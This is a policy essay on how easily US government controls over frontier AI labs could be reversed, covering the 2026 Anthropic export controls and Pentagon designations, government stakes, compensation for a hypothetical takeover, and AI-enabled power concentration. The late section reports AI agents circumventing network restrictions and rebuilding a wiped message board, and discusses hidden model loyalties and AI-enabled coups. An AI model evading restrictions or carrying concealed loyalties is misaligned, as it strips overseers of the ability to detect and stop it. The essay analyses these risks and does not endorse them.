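On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing powerful models. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order also gave the administration until August to create standard benchmarks for the security risks of new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*.

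Events in June cast doubt on whether the order's process was truly voluntary. When a member of Congress asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow that process. In late June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly that the process was not ideal.

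Under this system developers hand over the model itself as well as test results, which is more than Biden's reporting duty required. The administration that abolished that duty created this more intrusive system less than seventeen months later, after models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. If officials had learned from this improvement that the danger was greater, then by Posner and Vermeule's argument the return of government testing is poor evidence for a ratchet.

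Companies have also asked for firmer rules. On the day of the June 12 letter, Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. A statute would better protect companies from sudden orders, but only Congress could repeal it, whereas Lutnick could withdraw his letter by himself.

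### The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when it was cut off from its models' foreign users. In the fall of 2025, the department had demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened either to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which would shut it out of defense work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger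 to national security.

Hegseth did not carry out the second threat. It would have come closer to operating control than anything the government has done to an AI lab. Anthropic would have kept its owners and managers but lost the power to decide how one of its largest customers used its product.

On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. His department then issued formal designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

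One designation rested on a procurement law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage national security systems. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled against all three on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law also did not allow Hegseth to order contractors to boycott a company.

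The government had little evidence. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Two days after writing the memorandum, the official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin refused to delay her order by even a week, because the government had been under the earlier injunction for five months without showing that it caused any harm.

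Lin's ruling left the Defense Department free to stop buying from Anthropic. Anthropic had also argued, based on the *Youngstown* steel case, that Trump had no authority to order agencies to stop using Claude. Lin rejected that claim because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers.

The other designation is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Defense Department reviewed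 the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to allow certain military uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. That concern is about limits built into a model, so Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot access installed models does not fully answer it.

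The two rulings fit the earlier expectation that courts help owners most when the executive branch lacks clear statutory backing. They also show that the government gained an advantage by using two laws at once, because Anthropic had to defeat both designations to regain access to defense work.

Officials disagreed about whether the dispute was over. In early September Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic," and a day later Emil Michael, the undersecretary who wrote the memorandum, replied that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. One department can therefore keep its control over a firm while the government gives up another.

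On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress might also limit the designation power. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a courtroom report from July, mentioned a draft defense bill that would stop the government from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

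### Government shareholdings

The government has also begun to buy into private companies. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, so Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to receive anyway. In return, the government dropped its rights to reclaim an earlier grant or share in the profits from it. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

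Two other deals that summer took different forms. The Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and agreed to support the price of its products. The government received a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

By November 2026 the government had stakes in about 40 companies, and there had been talks about a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. A stake that size would rarely let the government outvote other shareholders, but it could still influence OpenAI by issuing export rules and awarding military contracts.

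Most of these holdings are too recent to test the ratchet thesis, and the rising number of stakes shows only that the government is still acquiring them. The government could easily sell its shares in a listed company such as Intel, but unlike Germany when it rescued Uniper, it did not commit to selling them by a set date.

### How the controls ended

| Control | In force | Who ended it | What remained |
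|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | October 2023–January 2025 | A new president | The Defense Production Act and a testing institute |
| Diffusion rule | Published January 2025, dropped that May | The Commerce Department under a new president | Older chip controls and general export powers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls | June 12–30, 2026 | The Commerce Department | Commitments on future models and a right to reimpose |
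| First Anthropic designation | March 2026; blocked after three weeks | A federal judge | The second designation |
| Second Anthropic designation | Since March 2026 | – | – |
| Pre-release access | Since June 2026 | – | – |
| Shareholdings | Since mid-2025 | – | – |

Of the four controls that have ended, executive officials ended three and a judge ended one. None expired, and Congress ended none, whereas the return of the railroads to private control in 1920 needed a new law to settle the terms. The newer controls were easy to drop because the government had no staff to dismiss, no property to hand back and no management to rebuild.

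The short duration of these controls is therefore weak evidence about how long a takeover would last, because a takeover would create all of those costs. The seven controls in the table are also not all independent cases. Three were imposed on Anthropic within four months, the first two ended because of the same election, and all seven come from one country. The longest that has ended lasted under fifteen months, and the American government was still running the railroads fifteen months after Wilson seized them. Higgs's thesis concerns what remains after many years, so these cases are too recent to test it.

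## How reversible each form of control over an AI lab would be

The US government could lift its export controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days because it only had to restore permission. If it had been running the company, it would have had to return the business, and some of the staff and customers would have left. The table lists ten controls, roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse. The entries and their order are inferences from earlier cases, because nobody has yet seen a government take over a frontier AI lab and return it.

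| Control | Default rule | Who can end it | What must be handed back | What cannot be handed back | Who gains if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting or testing duty | Continues | President, or Congress if it is in a statute | Nothing | What officials have learned | The testing agency |
| Priority order | Ends when the lab fills it | The agency that placed it | Computing capacity | Time lost on other work | The agency served first |
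| Export control | Continues | Commerce Department | Access for foreign users | Customers who have left | Foreign rivals |
| Exclusion from procurement | Continues | The department or a court | The right to compete | Work that has gone to rivals | Those rivals |
| Minority stake | Continues | The executive, by selling | Shares | Past decisions | The treasury, if the price rises |
| Release license | Continues | Congress | Freedom to release | Months of delay | Labs that already have licenses |
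| Golden share | Continues | The government or a court | A veto | Deals it prevented | Whoever the veto protects |
| Operating control | Depends on the statute | Congress, the president or a court | The running of the firm | Departed staff and customers | Agencies that use the lab |
| Full ownership | Continues | The government, if it finds buyers | The firm, by sale | The old owners' lost gains | Agencies, contractors, some staff |
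| Classification | Continues | The classifying agency | Permission to publish and share | The method's lead over rivals | Security officials, sometimes the lab |

### The cases behind the ranking

One signature ended President Biden's reporting duty, which suggests that such duties are the easiest to remove. AI companies have since proposed putting testing duties in a statute, which would make those duties harder to end. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory government testing before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under this proposal the testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests, which comes close to requiring a license.

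The rating for licenses is based on the history of transport regulation. For 75 years after 1920, railroads needed federal approval to issue stock. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and fares, came to protect the airlines from competition. President Jimmy Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would help passengers, according to Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A lab that has already paid for licensing may also come to value the barrier to newcomers. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth for startups.

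A priority order under the Defense Production Act should have few lasting effects, since it ends when the company has filled it, though contracts that already had priority kept it when the act lapsed in 2025. However, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic remove Claude's restrictions. If that had required retraining the model, the altered version would have remained after the order ended.

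The export controls of June 2026 ended quickly, but Anthropic's commitments on future models remained. Lifting a procurement exclusion may restore even less. By mid-June the Defense Department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to a department statement reported by Fortune (2026), and it no longer wanted to rely on a single provider. If the department withdrew its remaining designation, Anthropic could compete for that work but would not automatically get it back.

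A government can sell a minority stake in a listed company whenever there are buyers, as France did with its shares in Total. A golden share, which carries a veto over certain company decisions, gives the government nothing to sell, and Britain kept the one in BAA for 16 years. Thierer writes that the Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Workers at the plant now have a reason to defend the veto. If the government held a similar veto over an AI lab, agencies that want an old model kept in service might defend it.

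Operating control has had the most varied results. The American railroads returned to private control after 26 months, but British Steel moved from operating control to state ownership after 15 months. State ownership lasted less than five years at Saint-Gobain and 42 years in British electricity. Classification ranks as the least reversible because the Restricted Data category has remained in force for decades after the government's nuclear monopoly ended.

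### Eighteen months of operating control

Suppose Congress authorizes the government to run an AI lab with finances like Anthropic's from January 1, 2027, to June 30, 2028. Shareholders keep their shares, federal managers make the decisions, and the government collects the revenue and pays the bills, as it did with the railroads. Most of the figures in this example come from documents Anthropic prepared for its stock market listing.

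Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. It warned investors that staff who had joined for its safety mission might leave if they thought it was not living up to its values, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). California does not let employers enforce non-compete agreements, so those employees could join a rival immediately. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a pseudonymous writer who used to work at a frontier AI lab, expects a few senior safety researchers to leave first and many of the others to work less hard. If 2 percent of the original staff left each month, 30 percent would be gone by the return date. The government could hire replacements, but much of what the departing staff knew would not be written down.

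The lab would get its model weights back undamaged but out of date. In jhallard's scenario, a model the government obtains falls behind the best closed models within three months. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, so by mid-2028 anyone could probably download a better model than the one the government took over.

The lab's prospects would therefore depend on which models it had trained under federal managers and who owned them. The Federal Control Act of 1918 let the president order a railroad to add equipment, lend it the money and charge interest. A lab's owners might reasonably refuse to pay for a model that was built to military specifications and that they could not sell. The government might also keep copies of the lab's weights. A railroad company could count its locomotives when they were returned, but a lab cannot easily confirm that officials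 and contractors have deleted every copy.

A lab's computing bills would continue throughout any period of state control. Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026) gives the terms of the main contracts from an earlier draft of the filing. Anthropic owes Google at least $111.1 billion by July 2033, even if it uses less computing than that. It can cancel most of a deal with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, on 90 days' notice.

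Federal managers who wanted to save money could cancel only the flexible contracts. The owners would then get back a lab with less computing capacity and might have to replace the lost capacity through short-term deals, which Anthropic says cost significantly more.

The lab could also lose a rented data center without payment if its lease ended automatically when the government took the building. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tenant with such a lease had no claim to compensation.

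Customers could leave faster than staff could. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of data its models process, and a smaller share from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract (Dina, *We must pay Google the difference*, 2026). Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

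Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $17 billion. If expenses stayed at that level and revenue fell by a third at the start of federal control, the government would lose about $37 billion over 18 months.

The export controls of June 2026 give some reason to doubt so large a loss of customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the following quarter, down from 144 percent in the quarter before. But those controls lasted only 18 days, hardly long enough for a company to rebuild its software around another supplier's model, which it could easily do in 18 months.

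Officials would have learned how the lab trains its models, and the lab could not reverse that. Those officials might later buy from the lab's rivals or regulate them. If the government had classified a method, engineers without clearances still could not work with it on July 1, 2028.

### What the owners would be paid

The 1918 formula, based on average operating income over the previous three years, would not work for a lab like Anthropic, which made an operating loss in each period below. Its quarterly revenue still rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

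| Period | Operating result, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2024 | −2.98 |
| 2025 | −8.06 |
| January–June 2026 | −0.69 |
| July–September 2026 | −0.57 |
| Yearly average over the 33 months | −4.47 |

The formula would set the maximum rent below zero for a company that hoped to list at a value of about $1.4 trillion. Choosing a more profitable period hardly helps. Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 comes to $3.9 billion a year, whereas an investor who wanted a 5 percent return on $1.4 trillion would expect $70 billion a year, or $105 billion over the 18 months.

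The formula would also underpay the owners of a profitable, fast-growing lab. If a lab earned $1 billion, $4 billion and $16 billion in successive years, its owners would receive at most $7 billion a year, less than half its latest profit. Past earnings were a fair guide for most railroads because their business changed slowly. A lab pays for research and computing now to earn revenue later, so its past accounts understate what the owners are giving up.

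Under the Federal Control Act, the president could agree to any sum he found just if "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made past earnings a plainly unfair basis for compensation. A frontier lab would probably qualify, but the government and the lab's owners would then have to bargain without a formula. The act also allowed an interim payment of up to 90 percent of the estimated compensation, but this would help the owners little if estimates ranged from nothing to $70 billion.

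Courts would more likely ask what rent the owners could have obtained in the market, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took over a laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and returned it in March 1946. The Army kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the owners stayed as manager, but the company had no other plant where it could serve its regular customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year. The Supreme Court held that the government also had to pay for the use of the customer relationships, if a buyer would have paid for them.

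The *Kimball* ruling would help a lab's owners claim for lost customers, but it would also limit how much they could recover. The court refused to base compensation on what the property was worth to the government, so the owners of a model that could decide a war could not claim for its military value. A court would also have no comparable deals to consult, because no one rents out frontier labs. The $70 billion figure is probably too high, because the share price reflects hopes for growth long after the government would have returned the lab.

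### Arguments over nationalizing the labs

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would use the Defense Production Act to take AI companies without paying their owners. He argues that the owners control a weapon of mass destruction, which makes confiscation a question of sovereignty. But the act's power to requisition property expired in 1953, and the Constitution requires just compensation for private property the government takes. Confiscation might also be easier to reverse than Ackerman would like, because unpaid owners would keep pressing a later government to return the companies.

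In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) suggests, as a warning rather than a recommendation, that the government could take over Anthropic by taking only its two special classes of stock, and pay far less than the whole company is worth. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both classes. A trust holds the Class T stock, which elects most of the board, and a company organized by the founders would get the one Class F share, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. Neither class has any economic rights.

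Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and thinks a court might be skeptical. Under the reasoning in *Kimball*, the price should depend on what another buyer would pay for control, which could be a lot. But returning control would be legally simple, because ordinary investors would still own the business and the government would only have to give the special shares back to the trust and the founders. The lab could still have lost staff, customers and secrets by then, as in the 18-month example.

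Thierer opposes nationalization and government stakes in companies. He argues that officials would choose which companies succeed, companies would compete for political favor, and the government could influence models' answers. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His example of the Civil Aeronautics Board supports his worry about favoritism, but Congress eventually abolished the board. His concern about models' answers is harder to dismiss, because altered answers are much less visible than a change in air fares.

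Some forecasters expect "soft nationalization," in which the government gradually gains authority over labs that remain private. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that Washington will begin with reporting and testing, then require permission for some training and releases, and later draw labs into classified work. It predicts that Washington would seize a company only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

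Each of these measures would be easier to reverse than a seizure, but reversing all of them might not be. Suppose a lab is under six controls, and each has an 80 percent chance of ending within three years of the crisis. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all six end in that time is 26 percent. But one election could end several of them together, which would raise that chance.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private project in which the United States and its allies would develop frontier AI jointly with companies. The project would start with a pilot, expand if that went well, and then absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than efforts led by large technology companies or single countries. Governments could easily end the pilot,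 but once they had merged the competing projects, they might have no separate labs to return, as happened when Britain combined 14 steel companies in 1967. Allied governments would probably also want a say in any breakup.

### Whether a reversible control is too weak

A serious objection to easily reversed controls is that a lab expecting a control to end soon may wait it out, and a government may drop it under industry pressure while the danger remains. However, a control can be strict while it lasts, as the June 2026 export controls were. Reversible controls also suit decisions about release, because a government can end a delay but nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

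How easily a control should lapse depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the chance that the danger still exists on the expiry date, L the harm if the control lapses while the danger exists, and C the harm from keeping a control that is no longer needed. Letting the control lapse is better when pL is less than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is below C/(L + C).

For a testing duty that guards against a very large harm and imposes little burden, L might be 100 and C might be 5. The duty should then lapse only if the chance that the danger persists is below about 5 percent. Operating control is much more burdensome, so C might be 50. If testing and export controls would remain after the government left, L might be only 20, and the government should leave unless the chance that the danger persists is above about 71 percent.

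The objection therefore holds for safeguards against catastrophe that impose little burden, and these should continue by default. It is a much weaker argument for open-ended operating control, as long as lighter controls stay in force.

### Terms that would make a return easier

If the government takes operating control of a lab, keeping the company, its board and its shareholders in place would do the most to help return control to the owners later, as it did with the American railroads. But the owners could obstruct federal managers or lobby to regain control while the danger continued.

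The statute should set an expiry date that doesn't depend on another event, as the railroad deadline did. Each renewal should require its own recorded vote, so that Congress could not include it in a spending bill. However, Congress might then let a necessary control lapse through delay, as it did with the Defense Production Act in 2025.

Congress could also write the terms of return at the start. Martorelli counts 11 sections of the Transportation Act of 1920 that deal with ending federal control, and the act became law almost 16 months after the armistice. Settling the terms in advance would shorten the wait, but it would also slow a takeover when speed might matter most.

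An independent panel could set an interim payment to the owners within weeks and leave the final sum to a court. For a listed lab, the panel could start from the average share price before anyone expected a takeover. Paying the owners a yearly rent would give the government a reason to give up control, but a rent of tens of billions of dollars might also deter a takeover that the country needed.

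Keeping staff would also cost money. The government could let employees keep earning their shares and guarantee their value until the return date. Taxpayers would then be protecting some people who are already rich, and no payment would keep researchers who object to the government's aims.

Federal managers could be required to get the board's consent before signing or canceling any contract that runs past the return date. This would stop them from binding the owners for years or giving up computing capacity the lab would need later. But the board could block spending that the government considered urgent, and managers limited to short contracts would pay more for computing.

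On the first day, an outside auditor could list the lab's weights, code and data and seal a copy for the owners. Government work could then use separate copies, with a log of who holds each one. The extra copies would give thieves more targets, and keeping two sets of code would slow engineers down.

Classification could end on the return date, except for items an agency had justified keeping secret. Officials would have to justify those exceptions while they were still running the lab, and in their haste they might release something dangerous.

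## Whether advanced AI would weaken the forces that ended earlier controls

A law that sets a date for returning an AI lab to its owners works only if the officials running the lab obey it. Governments have usually obeyed such laws for other seized firms, partly because they needed the cooperation of taxpayers, workers, officials, investors and voters, who could refuse it. Seizing an AI lab might reduce that need in a way that seizing a railroad did not, because the lab's models could do some of those people's work.

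### The argument from lost dependence

Past cases cannot settle the question, because no government has yet controlled a technology that could replace so many people at once. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments gave up earlier controls partly because people they depended on could withhold money, labor or support.
2. Advanced AI will do much of the work that made governments depend on those people.
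3. The AI will obey a small group.
4. Elections, courts and rivals will not make up for the loss.

If all four hold, the people who direct very capable AI could keep control of a lab, or of much else, with less consent than earlier governments needed.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states and economies serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because neither can run without human work. They argue that both kinds of influence weaken gradually as AI takes over the work, even if nobody plots to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people could use AI to seize power without the many soldiers and officials that a coup has needed until now.

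AI might prolong state control of a lab without replacing everyone who could refuse to cooperate. Suppose officials gain 3 a year from keeping control and lose 5 a year from resignations, strikes and lost votes. In the earlier model, their net yearly benefit, n, is −2. If ending control means a one-time loss of 5 and they look ten years ahead, they give it up when n is below −0.5, as it is here. But if AI removes more than 30 percent of the yearly loss, n rises above −0.5 and they keep control.

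This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the cost of refusal falls in proportion to the work AI does. If control requires ten tasks and AI can do nine, the people who do the tenth can still block control by refusing. The cost of refusal might then stay near 5 until AI could do the last task, and the danger would increase quite suddenly.

### Evidence for the premises

The historical cases only partly support the first premise. The Railroad Administration depended on Congress for money, and a Senate filibuster in 1919 left it unable to pay its bills on time. But Truman returned the steel mills because he lost in court, and French policy on state ownership changed with elections. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such formal checks also depend on people who can refuse, because people interpret and enforce the law, and even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. They admit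 that this dependence is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources and so needs less from its citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and people who pay little tax participate less in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, predicts the same for governments that come to depend on AI taxes, and urges governments to pass such a tax while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The paper goes too far in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries suggest that citizens can lose political power, or never gain it, while living fairly well. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so earlier institutions seem to matter a great deal,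 although Norway still needs its citizens' work.

The second premise is a forecast, and the evidence so far is mixed. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that AI adoption is accelerating, but labor-market projections point more to people changing jobs than to human work disappearing. Soldiers and police also do physical work, which AI cannot take over without capable robots. *Embodied AI* (2025) predicts that such robots would concentrate power beyond what software alone would.

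Counting jobs may understate the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, says people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams won out because they were more efficient, but their output departed from human values, a growing share of important work could depart from those values too. A government official could keep their job but leave most of its judgments to a model, and would then be less likely to notice an order they should refuse.

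Advanced AI would most plausibly weaken the forces that ended earlier controls inside the labs themselves. If the government ran a lab against its staff's wishes, one of the main problems would be researchers leaving. But labs increasingly use AI to build AI, and if models did most of the research, a lab under federal control could lose a third of its staff and hardly slow down.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have three worries about obedience: leaders could openly build AI that is loyal to them rather than to the law, someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model that many agencies use, or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves.

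Current models do not reliably obey. According to a court ruling on Anthropic's exclusion from defense work, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). But a government that ran the lab could order its engineers to train the restrictions away.

Models also disobey their developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. After the company wiped a message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of restarting. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because autonomous agents can break the law and act against the regime, and because unemployment produces disaffected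 citizens. That may be so, but a disobedient model is a poor safeguard because it could escape officials' control without returning any power to the public.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Voters can still remove a government that needs no taxes from them, but AI may make it cheaper to change their minds. In the theoretical model of *Polarization by Design* (2025), leaders need public support for their policies, and cheaper persuasion lets an unchallenged elite divide society faster. Where rivals take turns in office, leaders have a reason to hold back from dividing it, because a divided society is also easier for their opponents to win over. The model suggests that the prospect of losing office still restrains leaders when persuasion is cheap, though real elections may not follow it.

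Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual-disempowerment scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them don't organize to prevent catastrophe, whereas real societies argue, mobilize and sometimes reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Jedlička's objection is strongest while governments still need people's cooperation, because strikes and votes still count then. If the public becomes alarmed only after AI runs the police, it may be too late to act.

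### One project or several

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the government could take direct control of AGI development without literally nationalizing the labs.

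*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note by the research group Forethought, finds both main arguments for merging Western AGI projects uncertain. Pooling computing power might extend the American lead over China, or it might prompt China to pool its own. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government security, but it might attract more serious attacks.

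The effect on power is clearer. Merging the labs would remove the rivals with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and would tie the remaining project more closely to the government. Rules could make the project share its models, for instance by letting many companies adapt them and sell access, but the sharing would last only as long as the policy. A lab with competitors has to sell its best models to survive. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that merging would do more harm than good.

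Belfield ranks a national project as the most secure, followed by an allied project and then a corporate one, but warns that someone could misuse a national project to undermine democracy. Even *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate projects may find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

These are serious reasons to coordinate the labs, but Forethought's point about rules is decisive on whether control could be reversed. The people running a single project would be the ones able to break its rules, and no outside lab could easily tell if they had.

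### What might still force a return

Competition among labs is a limited safeguard. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to figures cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Three suppliers are much better than one, but all three are American, so one government could take control of them all. Competition also makes it easier for a government to ignore any single lab's refusal. When Anthropic would not drop its last two restrictions, the Defense Department moved work to other suppliers. Rival countries would limit what any one government could do abroad, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that rivalry to push governments to replace people with AI faster.

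Models that anyone can download give citizens, opposition parties and other countries some of the same abilities as the government. They also let officials use AI without a lab's consent. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding a model's weights can use them on its own terms, because no company can withdraw them. Computing power also matters, since someone with the same model but a hundredth of the computing power could do roughly a hundredth of the work with it.

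Courts remain a check, but a limited one where national security is involved. The majority that upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September 2026 left it to the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has told the full court that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. If Henderson's view prevails, labs will be freer to refuse such demands, though any ruling depends on officials to carry it out.

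Oversight of how the government uses AI would address the argument more directly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building models that refuse to help anyone seize power, and auditing them for hidden loyalties. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as identifiable people being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and being held accountable if they fail to. Outside evaluators do not control the labs today by that standard, because they can warn about problems but have no power to stop anything. The same test could apply to a government agency running a lab.

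AI could also make controls easier to end. If models could continuously check a lab's code and activity logs, a few inspectors might be able to supervise a private lab that officials would otherwise insist on running themselves. Models could also sort secret files for release and help new managers learn how the lab works. All this would lower E, the cost of ending control, but that helps only when officials lose by keeping control. If they can safely ignore refusals and n is positive, they will keep control no matter how low E is.

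### When private control is hard to reverse

Depending less on people could protect a lab's owners as well as a government. A company whose models do its research has less to fear from a walkout, and one that earns enough can spend heavily on politics. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that governments rely on the companies they regulate, sometimes for their own operations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that corporate or state power concentrated through AI infrastructure will be nearly impossible to reverse. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress sped up enough.

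Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, concludes that the state must take the labs from their "oligarchs." Khanna (2026), replying in *Who should own AI?* to two economists who had argued for nationalizing parts of the industry, would rather have the state act as a referee. Ackerman is right that private control can also become entrenched, but nationalization would give the same models to people who already command the army and the police.

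*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a useful standard for all these claims. Concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone predicting it must explain why the available remedies would fail. That explanation is still weak for private labs, since a single letter from the Commerce Department in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off two models for every customer. The government's power over labs could weaken if agencies came to rely on one lab's models and could no longer replace them within months.

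A government that avoids every control for fear of making it permanent therefore takes a risk too. As the labs grow richer and more useful to it, S, the difficulty of starting a control, may rise until the government cannot impose even a justified one. This is a reason to establish testing and a power to block releases while the state can still enforce them without taking over a lab.

### Signs to watch

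Working through scenarios can show that certain assumptions would lead to lasting state control, and which of them matter most. There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability of that outcome, but the assumptions have consequences that people can observe.

| What to watch | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Public revenue | Taxes on a few AI companies replace taxes on wages | Most revenue still depends on people's work |
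| Police and armed forces | AI can carry out orders with no person able to refuse | People must approve serious actions, and sometimes refuse |
| Government's AI suppliers | One lab, or one merged project | Several labs that can refuse without punishment |
| Access to the best models | Insiders' lead over everyone else grows | Legislators, courts and outside testers get comparable models |
| Power to stop a system | Labs build faster than anyone can check | A named person has a stop that outsiders have seen tested |

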